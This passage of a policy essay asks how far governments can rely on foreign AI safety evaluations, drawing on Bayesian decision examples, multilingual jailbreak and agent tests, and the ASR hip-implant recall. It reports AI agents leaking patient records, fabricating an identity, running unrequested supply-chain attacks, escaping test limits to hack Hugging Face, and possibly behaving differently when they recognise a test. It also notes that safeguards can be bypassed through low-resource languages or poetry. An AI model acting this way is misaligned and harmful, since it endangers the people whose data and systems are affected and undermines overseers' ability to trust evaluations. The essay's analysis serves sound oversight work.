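The regulator then receives a result from the lenient test. Of 1,000 such models, 500 are dangerous. The test flags 200 of these and 50 safe ones, and it passes 300 dangerous models and 450 safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 300 in 750, or 40 percent, chance of being dangerous. This is still above the threshold of 37.5 percent, so a regulator that knows the test is lenient orders the defences whatever the result. It loses 3, the same as without the test.

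If the regulator believes that the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, it expects only 100 dangerous models to get a clean result, alongside 450 safe ones. It therefore puts the chance of danger after a clean result at 18 percent and waits, expecting a loss of 0.45 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.15 per model. In truth, the test flags 250 models, with a loss of 3 each, and lets through 300 dangerous ones, with a loss of 8 each, so the true expected loss is 0.25 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.15. The regulator thinks that the test has reduced its expected loss by 0.85, when the test has increased it by 0.15.

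The same mistake is harmless at a prior of 30 percent, as the third row of this table shows.

| Prior | Test really catches | Regulator believes it catches | After a clean result | True expected loss | Loss with no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 80% | Waits | 1.41 | 2.40 |
| 30% | 40% | 40% | Waits | 2.01 | 2.40 |
| 30% | 40% | 80% | Waits | 2.01 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | Waits | 2.15 | 3.00 |
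| 50% | 40% | 40% | Acts | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | Waits | 3.15 | 3.00 |

The regulator with a 30 percent prior would not have put defences in place without a test. It overrated the lenient test, but a clean result did not change what it did, and the flags still helped. Missed dangers leave the country worse off than having no test only if the regulator overrates the test and a clean result makes it drop a precaution it would otherwise have taken. A test that flags too many safe models can also do harm. If the 80 percent test wrongly flagged 70 percent of safe models, and the same regulator still believed the figure was 10 percent, needless defences would raise its expected loss to 2.67, against 2.4 without a test.

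The regulator doesn't need to know the catch rate precisely, only to judge whether it is high enough. With a prior of 50 percent and the same 10 percent of false alarms, following the test's results is better than ordering the defences outright if the test catches more than 46 percent of dangerous models. If the regulator thinks that catch rates of 80 percent and 40 percent are equally likely, it can use the average, 60 percent, and go without the defences after a clean result. That is a sensible choice, although it will sometimes turn out badly.

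A regulator that rejects a good test because it is foreign also raises its expected loss, by 0.99 at the lower prior and 0.85 at the higher one. In this example, both figures are far more than the 0.15 lost by trusting the lenient test too much. The comparison would change with a worse test. If the test caught no dangerous models and the regulator still believed it caught 80 percent, overtrust would add 1.15 to its expected loss, bringing it to 4.15. These calculations don't show how often officials make either mistake.

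### When the tester chooses what to publish

The discussion so far assumes that the institute reports its result, whatever it is. But institutes keep some findings private, and developers choose which tests their own reports cover. An official might fear that a tester with an interest in reassuring people could mislead even a careful reader.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies this problem with a prosecutor and a judge. Both think there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and the prosecutor always wants a conviction. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants. The judge knows how he designed it, so an incriminating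 report raises her estimate of guilt to exactly 50 percent. She then convicts, because the model assumes that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. She convicts 60 percent of defendants although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

The prosecutor gains a lot, but the judge doesn't lose. Without the investigation, she would acquit everyone and be right 70 times in 100. With it, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right 70 times.

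The same design works on the regulator with the 50 percent prior. Suppose that the tester wants no emergency defences, perhaps to stay on good terms with the developer. The test that best serves this aim catches 40 percent of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. Of 1,000 models, it passes 300 dangerous ones and 500 safe ones, so the chance of danger after a clean result is 37.5 percent, exactly the threshold. The regulator is indifferent and, by the same convention, waits. It now waits for 800 models instead of none, but its expected loss is 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 3, as before. The tester can't make a regulator who knows the design lose more than this, because the regulator would ignore a test that left it worse off. But if the regulator took clean results at face value, the tester could pass every model, and the regulator would wait every time, with an expected loss of 4.

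Concealment works in much the same way. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the sender hide results doesn't change the outcome, provided that whatever the sender releases is verifiable and the receiver knows which test took place. The receiver can then treat silence as evidence. Suppose an institute runs the 80 percent test on half of all models and publishes only the clean results, and the regulator's prior is again 30 percent. Out of 1,000 models, the regulator hears nothing about 500 that the institute didn't test and 155 that it flagged. Of these 655 models, 270 (41 percent) are dangerous, so silence is a reason to order defences. If the regulator does so, its expected loss is 2.2, compared with 1.9 if the institute published everything and 2.4 if it published nothing. A regulator that treats silence as no news waits and loses 2.4, the same as it would without the reports.

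Selective reporting does more damage when it hides the quality of the test. A developer could run the 80 percent test five times and publish only the most favourable run. If the errors in each run are independent, the published result will flag a dangerous model only if all five runs catch it, which happens 33 percent of the time. A regulator with a prior of 50 percent who thinks there was one run will relax after a clean result and lose 3.18 on average. A regulator who knows about the five runs will see that a clean result means little, order the defences and lose 3.

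Government influence has a similar effect. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank publishes either an honest report or whatever its political leader wants, and the company reading it can't tell which it is. If an institute has the 80 percent test but issues a clean result on government orders half the time, its published results flag 40 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 percent of safe ones. A reader who suspects interference can use those lower figures. The report then loses much of its value, but the reader is no worse off than without it.

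All of this assumes that the reader knows how the tester produces its results. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) includes this in its basic model, where the receiver sees which test the sender chose before seeing the outcome. Medicine comes fairly close to meeting this assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its sponsors registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient, so readers can find out that the trial existed and how it was designed. AI testers have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, but they could announce each evaluation when it starts, say what kind of danger it covers, and report how many runs they made.

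Without such information, a reader can easily overrate a test. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, although in their model of lobbying a sponsor gains nothing by skewing a study for a fully rational politician. One of several explanations they offer is that the intended readers are not fully rational. Ahmed and Salow cite a 1989 finding by the economist John Geanakoplos that Good's theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value. A careful reader has little to fear from a selective tester, so selective testing is a smaller risk for a well-staffed ministry than for one where nobody has time to ask what the tester left out.

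### Reading costs and other people's reactions

Using a report takes time, because someone has to find it, understand it, check which version of the model the institute tested and explain the findings to a minister. If that work amounts to a loss of 0.5 in the units of the example, the regulator with the 30 percent prior should read the results of the 80 percent test, worth 0.99, and skip those of the lenient test, worth 0.39. With the 50 percent prior, any time spent on the lenient test is wasted. The regulator can work this out before reading the result, by asking whether even a clean one would change its decision. Waiting for a report can also do more harm than the work of reading it, if the regulator puts off its defences in the meantime.

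Other people's reactions are a bigger problem, because the regulator can judge the test perfectly and still end up worse off. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses to information can lower welfare. Kamenica notes, for example, that a planner might make everyone better off by revealing only part of what it knows about banks' solvency, even if everyone is fully rational.

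A weak test can be worse than no test if hospitals and electricity companies take fewer precautions after a clean result. Suppose the regulator has a prior of 30 percent and knows that the lenient test catches only 40 percent of dangerous models. If nobody else reacted to the result, the test would cut the expected loss from 2.4 to 2.01. But suppose hospitals put off software updates when a respected foreign institute finds nothing, so that an attack causes a loss of 11 instead of 8. The regulator still waits after a clean result, because a 22 percent chance of losing 11 comes to about 2.4, less than the 3 that the defences cost. Its expected loss is now 0.19 × 3 + 0.18 × 11 = 2.55, compared with 2.4 without the test.

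The regulator can't solve this by ignoring the report, since the hospitals have already seen it. It can tell them what the test missed, or require the updates regardless of test results. With a better test, the report would also do more good than harm in more cases, despite such reactions. The report does net harm once the cost of an attack exceeds about 10 with the lenient test, but that cost would have to exceed 24 with the 80 percent test.

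## How well do foreign results describe the risks in another country?

A rigorous test from one country can still be a poor guide to the risks in another. Adan and colleagues separate technical adequacy, which covers rigour and scale, from contextual validity, which is whether an evaluation fits the places it is meant to inform. A test's detection rate for dangerous models comes from the tester's own setting, and for some dangers the rate will be lower elsewhere.

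### Hacking and dangerous biology

Results on a model's skill at finding software flaws apply best to other countries, because attackers can strike from abroad and banks in Nairobi and London run many of the same operating systems. Biology results also apply widely, because a pathogen works the same way everywhere. Countries differ, though, in how much people could already do without the model and how easily they can get equipment and DNA. A country with few trained biologists may have fewer people whom the model could help, but an outbreak that starts abroad could still reach it.

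Foreign results are harder to apply to local software. No British test range includes a tax platform that a local contractor wrote fifteen years ago. A model might be worse at attacking it because the code is unfamiliar, or better because nobody has patched it.

An official can take a foreign hacking score as evidence of what a model can do, but not as the odds of a break-in at home. In the hacking half of the international network's July 2025 exercise on AI agents, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly released models on 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the instructions or removing a tool made little difference. Doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens added almost no successes, although the British institute later found that Mythos Preview was still improving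 at 100 million. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, worsened one model's results and barely affected the other's. The choice of puzzle set mattered most, because one set was far harder than the other. On about half of the easier puzzles, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

### Safeguards in other languages

Most research on safeguards uses English prompts, so a ministry in Dar es Salaam may learn little about the responses its own citizens will get from a refusal rate measured in London. After a pilot in November 2024, the network tested whether English results hold in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025) first described it.

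The full report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards), but some languages got only part of it. Another language model judged each answer, then people from the institutes did, and the results used the human verdict. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm.

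On average, 85 percent of one model's answers and 74 percent of the other's were acceptable. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result, a moderate gap. Results were weakest on jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

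Some failures were subtle. When asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, a model answering in English advised the user to avoid contact and report it. The Farsi answer was similar in many ways but advised talking to the neighbour. Translation could also make a test invalid. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but the Canadian annotator pointed out that its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

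These were single runs on two models, neither at the frontier. The institutes stressed that they were studying methods, and the results are indicative at best.

### Agents, fraud and false safety

In the other half of the July 2025 exercise, agents carried out tasks in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Each language had 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, with simulated tools such as email and payments. In some tasks the user openly asked for something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, or a careless agent would have exposed private data.

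The larger, closed model passed between 33 and 57 percent of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46 percent. The smaller, open-weight model passed between 14 and 35 percent, with a mean of 23 percent. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model's results. In Kiswahili, the smaller model passed none of the 29 tasks in which a user openly tried to get sensitive information. The larger model sometimes shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking.

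A pass rate like this reflects both safety and competence. Agents also failed if they refused an innocent task or could not complete it, and in English they failed to complete about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. In Farsi, the Canadian team found that such failures could instead make agents look safer, because agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it when the translated tools broke. The team concluded that the models were less capable in Farsi, not safer, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A reassuring result in a poorly supported language may therefore not hold for the next model.

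Fraud also depends on how people pay. Some of the tasks Kenya contributed referred to M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile money service. For the Hindi version, the translators replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money, and some references to international bank account numbers with UPI, India's instant payment system. A test built around European bank transfers would have missed much of this.

### Who can judge the answers

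Software can translate test prompts into another language and a language model can grade the replies, but the grading proved difficult. Seah and colleagues compared two language models' verdicts on the agents with those of human annotators. The better model disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. For most kinds of task, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

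In Kiswahili, the automated judges disagreed with the Kenyan annotators on about two-fifths of the tasks. The annotators passed only 35 percent, so a judge that failed every task would have agreed with them about as often. The judges were usually too lenient. For instance, some passed an agent that had started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question.

Vij and colleagues found a different order in the earlier exercise, with disagreement highest in Japanese (19 percent) and Telugu (15 percent) and below 5 percent in Kiswahili. So one successful exercise isn't enough for a state to assume that automated judging is safe in its language. Four Korean reviewers also often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Even so, a foreign institute's score in Telugu deserves little weight if no Telugu speaker checked the answers.

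### What later tests found

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in more languages. They wrote and translated prompts in Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Kiswahili and Yoruba, some about local matters such as forging a Nigerian exam result. They sorted the answers into refusals, harmful help and *deflections*, in which the model seemed not to have understood. The table gives the percentages of refusals and harmful help for four of their models, and the remaining answers were deflections.

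| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful help, English | Harmful help, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 53.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 13.9 | 32.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful help more than twice as often in the African languages as in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro also refused much less, but it gave hardly any more harmful help because it deflected most of the requests it would have refused in English. Grok 4.3 gave less harmful help than it did in English. An official could not have predicted these differences from the English results alone, or corrected for them with a single adjustment for "African languages".

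*LSR* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in four West African languages, though some of the answers that weren't refusals may have been confused rather than helpful. In a smaller test, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts (9 percent) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With only 75 prompts, the true English rate could still be nearly 5 percent. The gap was smaller than one researchers measured on GPT-4 in late 2023, but this is weak evidence of progress because the models were different.

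For South Asia, *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 languages with 6,000 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health. It reports that the verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. If that means agreement in all 12 languages at once, the models were more consistent than the figure suggests. If each version independently got the usual verdict 84 percent of the time, all 12 would match for only about 12 percent of prompts. The errors also went both ways, since some models refused harmless requests in less common scripts, which would be a failure in a public service meant to answer farmers' ordinary questions.

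Sellers often add a separate filter that screens prompts and answers. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) reports that some filters score above 97 out of 100 in English but do not perform as well in African languages.

Nearly all these figures rest partly on automated judges. Akinode and colleagues had native speakers check 1,500 answers and found that the judge agreed with them less in languages with less text for training models. Several teams found a gap using different prompts and models, so its existence seems well supported, but its size in any one language is much less certain.

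The language gap in safeguards also affects countries where few people speak the languages concerned. Akinode and colleagues cite a 2023 study that got past GPT-4's safeguards by writing in Zulu, and a fraudster in Manchester could use a translation tool to try the same. Attackers can also succeed without using such a language. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. The language gap therefore changes a country's risk from determined attackers only a little. It matters more for people who write in Hausa because they speak it, and who may get dangerous advice without trying to get past any safeguards.

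### Versions, simulations and missing names

A foreign report may describe a model that is no longer on sale. The provider withdrew Grok 3 and Grok 4 while Akinode and colleagues were still testing them. In the African languages, Grok 3 had given harmful help in 31.5 percent of cases and Grok 4 in 9 percent, so a buyer who applied the older result to the newer model would have overestimated the risk about threefold. With Mythos Preview, a buyer would have underestimated the risk, because a newer version completed an attack that the earlier one had failed. A local reseller can also add its own instructions, filters or tools, which can change a model's behaviour even though its name stays the same. A foreign institute's test of the original model does not cover these additions.

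Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the English tests, Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases for the larger agent and five for the smaller in which the agent seemed to know that it was in a simulation. One agent made up an identity and submitted an application for a US social security number, then described the exercise as a simulation to use responsibly. If such an agent would have refused in real life, the test made it look worse than it is. It would be more worrying if an agent behaved well because it suspected a test, or hid a skill, since the result would then be too reassuring. The exercise was not designed to measure this. The Singapore team also saw a risk that an attacker could get an agent to do harm by persuading it that it was in a simulation.

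More realistic tools would reduce the problem but not remove it. Reporting how often the agents mentioned being in a test, as this report partly does, at least helps foreign readers judge how far to trust the results.

Besides test questions about weapons, public reports can also leave out which model got which result. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but don't match them to their scores. Seah and colleagues do not name their agents, and the Japanese chapter uses letters that may not match those in the rest of the report. A Kenyan hospital that reads about the agent that passed none of those 29 tasks cannot find out whether that is the agent it is about to buy. Anonymity probably made it easier for nine governments to publish together, and it does no harm to researchers who want to improve testing methods, but it hides the most useful fact from buyers. The multilingual exercise's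 datasets are public, so a state can at least run the same prompts on a named model. Akinode and colleagues name their models and also publish their data, code and human judgments.

### Are foreign results useless, then?

Foreign evaluations are still worth using despite these gaps, but they are a better reason to add a precaution than to drop one. If a model has broken into a realistic network in a British test, it still has that ability when used in another country or language. If the model failed or refused, a newer version or a prompt in another language might still succeed.

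In the earlier example, the regulator's foreign test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Suppose that half of the dangerous models are dangerous to this country only in ways that the test does not cover, such as harmful advice in the local language. The test flags these no more often than safe models, so its overall catch rate drops to 45 percent. If the regulator initially puts the chance of danger at 30 percent, using the test still cuts its expected loss from 2.4 to about 1.9. If it starts at 50 percent, a clean result leaves a 38 percent chance of danger, just above the point at which defences are worth ordering. The regulator should then order them whatever the test finds, so the test has no value to it.

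The result depends on how much of the danger is local, and that differs from decision to decision. The table gives rough judgments.

| Decision | Gaps that matter little | Gaps that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patching | Language, withheld test questions | A newer, more capable version |
| Rules on DNA orders | Language, local public services | A report too vague to show what help the model gave |
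| Fraud warnings to bank customers | Withheld test questions | Language, local payment systems |
| Buying a chatbot for a public service | Withheld test questions | Language, local law, version, unnamed models |
| Letting an agent run equipment | Language, if staff work in English | Version, local equipment, recognition of tests |

In procurement, a failed foreign test is more useful than a passed one. A ministry short of time can reasonably reject a model that freely gives harmful help in English, because it will probably do no better in Amharic, although Grok 4.3 is an exception. A model that passes in English is worth testing in Amharic, with Amharic speakers reading the answers.

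## Does borrowed assurance create false confidence?

A foreign test can leave a country worse off through false confidence only if officials make several mistakes. They must take "tested" to mean "passed", forget the test's limits, and drop a precaution they would otherwise have kept. One mistake doesn't inevitably lead to the next. Each would leave its own evidence, and for some of them the evidence is thin.

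### When "tested" sounds like "passed"

When people hear that a product was tested, they are often right to assume it passed. A regulator examines a medicine and can keep it off the shelves, so its sale in a pharmacy shows that the results were good enough. This reasoning fails for frontier models because the British institute cannot block their sale, so a model that did badly in its tests can go on sale as soon as one that did well.

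OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Shortly afterwards, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model the British institute had been unable to test before release. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute was still working closely with developers to make models safer and had tested Astra before its public release, but gave no result. The reply addressed whether the institute still had access to new models and did not claim that Astra was safe. But an official in another country who read only this reply would have learned that a public institute had examined the model and that OpenAI had then released it, which is roughly what a patient knows about an approved medicine.

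The institute published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra took serious hostile actions that nobody had requested, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are among its safeguards against misuse, and the institute warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. A ministry that concluded from the report that the released product had failed would therefore be making the same mistake as one that assumed it had passed.

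According to Yeni Safak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures. A listener could easily mistake this for approval, which a voluntary review does not grant.

Neither statement proves that anyone was misled. Researchers would have to measure how often people take "tested" to mean "passed". They could give procurement officials the same developer's document about a model and tell half of them that a foreign institute had also tested it, without giving the result. Each official would then estimate the chance that the model does something unauthorised and choose safeguards for the contract. A small rise in trust would be reasonable, since a developer that lets outsiders test its model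 may be more careful than one that doesn't. If the officials who heard about the test also asked for noticeably fewer safeguards, hearing about it would have raised their trust more than it should. Another group could read the actual findings, to see whether the details correct this.

The argument that borrowed assurance gives governments false confidence about AI rests on examples like Astra, not on experiments. Experiments on shoppers and product labels would be indirect evidence at best, because a ministry can ask its advisers what a label means. A small ministry may have no such advisers, which is one reason to run an experiment there.

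### How caveats drop out

It is easier to trace whether a caveat is carried from one document to the next than to find out what readers believe. In December 2025 the British institute published a report on two years of testing. In the accompanying release, Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government first announced that safeguards were improving. It mentioned in the next sentence that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, but ended that sentence with the "huge strides" that developers were making. Its main evidence of improvement was that the institute's testers had needed several hours, instead of minutes, to find a general way round a newer model's safety rules, which is a large improvement but still not long for a determined attacker.

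The trade publication Computer Weekly ran the headline *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The article does mention that every system was vulnerable, but an official who saw only the headline would have learned just the more reassuring half of the finding.

Developers can also add caveats after they publish test results. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published its own long account of the model's tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days later, it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A ministry that had copied the launch-day summary into a briefing would have missed this caveat.

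A lost caveat would matter most in the note to the minister, the tender and the supplier's brochure. Outsiders seldom see the note, so they can only partly trace how a finding was passed on. An auditor with access could list the limits in the original technical report and check which of them appear in each later document. A briefing that drops "with the safeguards switched off" makes a finding sound more alarming than it is, while one that drops "on these tasks only" makes a clean result sound more reassuring than it is.

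### Cover for doing nothing

A respected foreign institute's test can give an official who wants to postpone an expensive safeguard a reason that will survive scrutiny. If something goes wrong, "the British tested it" is a better defence than "the supplier assured us". Press statements can't establish that officials have this motive. Minutes or memos that cite a foreign test as the reason for dropping a planned safeguard would be better evidence. If similar ministries that had not seen the result kept the safeguard, the test would look like the cause and not just the excuse.

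Parliaments can expose some of this false confidence. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how confident the government was in developers' own safety tests before release, and whether it still thought voluntary commitments were enough. If a minister in a smaller state answered such a question by citing British evaluations, and had no precautions of their own to list, that would come close to showing that borrowed assurance had created false confidence.

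The Astra case offers no evidence that an official dropped a safeguard. Medical regulation has a longer record, and one Australian case is documented well enough to check.

### The ASR hip implant

The ASR was a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. One version, for hip resurfacing, capped the head of the thighbone, while the ASR XL replaced it. About 5,500 people in Australia and 93,000 worldwide received an ASR implant, according to the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry report. Many needed revision surgery to replace the implant, and the committee heard from patients whose blood contained high levels of cobalt and chromium.

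Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), allowed the resurfacing version onto the market in 2004 and the XL in 2005 on the basis of a European certificate from BSI, a British standards body supervised by the British regulator. The health department explained in the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2014) that the TGA accepted such certificates for most devices and did not have to look at the primary test data. At the time, both Europe and Australia placed hip implants in a class below the one that gets the closest scrutiny, though both later moved them up. When Nick Xenophon, an independent senator, asked whether Europe tested all 12 of the devices concerned or only one or two, the department replied that the TGA did not routinely receive information about the testing of individual devices.

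Market entry therefore rested almost entirely on the foreign certificate. The department wrote of taking European assessments "into consideration", but nobody in Australia had to weigh the evidence again, so this was closer to what WHO calls recognition than to reliance. The American regulator regarded the resurfacing procedure as new and required a clinical trial. DePuy submitted its data in late 2007 and withdrew the application in 2009, so the resurfacing version never went on sale in the United States.

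Australia also had a national joint replacement registry, which reports every year how often each type of implant needs revision. The Parliament of Australia published a timeline of what the registry found and how the regulator and the company responded.

| Date | What a registry reported | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Resurfacing version: no significant difference in revision rates | The implant stayed on sale |
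| September–October 2007 | Resurfacing version: more revisions than expected | The company agreed to warn surgeons and supply only those with extra training; the TGA told regulators abroad |
| October 2008 | Resurfacing version: high again; XL: high with one type of stem | The TGA had paused its follow-up process for an internal review, which ended in July 2009 |
| October 2009 | Both versions high, the XL with any stem | The TGA expected the company to justify further supply |
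| December 2009 | No new report | The company removed both versions from the Australian market |
| August 2010 | New British data: 12 to 13 percent of patients had revision surgery within five years | DePuy recalled the implants worldwide |

### Did reliance fail, or the follow-up?

Reliance failed at the start because the certificate let an implant into Australia without anyone there asking how it performed in patients. The Senate committee saw merit in requiring at least two years of clinical evidence before a device goes on the register. But it is far from certain that a closer look in 2004 would have caught the fault, since the registry's figures still showed no significant difference two years after approval. Johnson & Johnson argued that some problems emerge only after long use. That argument suited the company, but it is also plausible for a joint that wears out slowly.

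The resurfacing version stayed on the market for 26 months after the registry flagged it in October 2007. The TGA's expert group of surgeons thought the likely cause of the problem was the difficulty of placing the implant correctly, so it endorsed training. By May 2008, 15 surgeons had given up the implant and 16 intended to keep using it. The TGA then paused to review whether its process was fair to manufacturers, and concluded that it was. *Additional Comments by Independent Senator Nick Xenophon* called the regulator "unacceptably slow" and noted that the expert group did not discuss September 2008 data until December 2009. One patient who gave evidence to the inquiry received a resurfacing implant in November 2008, more than a year after the warning. A surgeon removed it two years later and found extensive damage to bone and soft tissue.

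The health department defended its record by pointing out that use of the implant fell sharply in the 18 months after the first measures, and that it came off the Australian market eight months before the worldwide recall. Both points are accurate, but it is less clear how much credit the regulator deserves. In the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2011), Xenophon asked whether the TGA had required the withdrawal or merely presented its data to the company. The department later said that DePuy "elected" to withdraw the implant after the TGA raised concerns.

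The record doesn't show that false confidence in the European certificate made Australian experts slow to blame the implant. They blamed surgical technique, and the same explanation persisted in Britain, where BSI had issued the certificate. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, a journal article on the ASR in the UK, lists company guidance and a regulator's notice on positioning the implant, both issued after the Australian withdrawal. Officials may find it hard to believe that a product already in use is at fault, whoever approved it. A state that had run its own tests could make the same mistake, perhaps more stubbornly.

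The journal's history also reports that the Australian registry issued its warnings before the registry for England and Wales first showed high revision rates. Australia had relied on Britain's approval, but it learned of the fault before Britain did because it tracked its own patients.

### What a registry of AI systems would have to count

The joint registry was useful because it recorded both how many people received each implant and how many of them needed another operation. Those numbers gave a failure rate for each implant, so a bad one stood out. Most collections of AI incidents do not include the number of users. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles. Its entry on Astra's launch, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), is a short AI-written summary with an explanation of why the launch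 counts as an incident or hazard. This helps officials notice a problem, but they cannot use it to work out whether one model fails more often than another, because nobody has recorded how many organisations use each.

A government could start by having each of its agencies record which model and version it uses, for what purpose, and which tools the supplier has connected to it. The tools matter because a model that behaves well on its own may cause trouble once it can send emails or edit files, much as the ASR XL hip implant looked poor in 2008 only in combination with one type of stem. Agencies would also need an agreed list of failures to report, the equivalent of revision surgery for implants. The list could begin with unauthorised access, leaked records, dangerous advice to a member of the public and emergency shutdowns.

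Yearly reports would be too slow. The ASR had been on sale for about three years before the registry flagged it, and many AI models are off the market sooner than that. A small country may also have too few installations to reveal a fault. Suppose a fault appears in 1 percent of installations each year. A state with 100 installations has a 37 percent chance of seeing no case that year. If five such states share their records, the chance that they see no case between them falls below 1 percent.

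The Australian case also suggests deciding in advance what happens after a warning. The TGA did not ask the company to justify further supply until October 2009, two years after the first clear signal. A ministry could write into its contracts that if failures reach a set rate, the supplier must explain them within weeks or lose access to the ministry's systems. Otherwise the product may stay in use even after the registry detects its failures.

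### What officials would believe without foreign tests

The risk that foreign evaluations create false confidence should be weighed against what officials would believe without them. Many would rely on the developer's account, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* notes that no common standard governs the quality or consistency of developers' own safety research. Outside researchers regularly find gaps that the companies' own teams leave, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In one case, Italian academics used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model.

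When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported that the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope, and that it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. In the British simulations, Astra went outside its scope more often than Sol. Both results can be right because the settings differed, but a ministry with only OpenAI's account would not know that the ranking depends on the test.

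*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, compares the British finding with OpenAI's own numbers. On one test built to tempt a model into misbehaving, the rate of misbehavior fell from 55.4 percent for Sol to zero for Astra, but in realistic work environments it fell only by a factor of two or three. The post concludes that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing the underlying cause. That explanation is possible, but the post is too confident in ruling out others. Still, an official who reads the exchange would ask the supplier better questions.

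This reply works for officials who read the findings, but less well for those who hear only that a test took place. Those officials may add the institute's reputation to the developer's claims and trust both more.

Foreign institutes can also lower confidence. On 29 November 2026 the British institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that might soon build their successors without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning of "significant limitations" in current safety techniques. The institute saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham passed on the warning to a parliamentary committee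 the next day. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that he had asked the institute to publish the letter and was offering its expertise to other countries.

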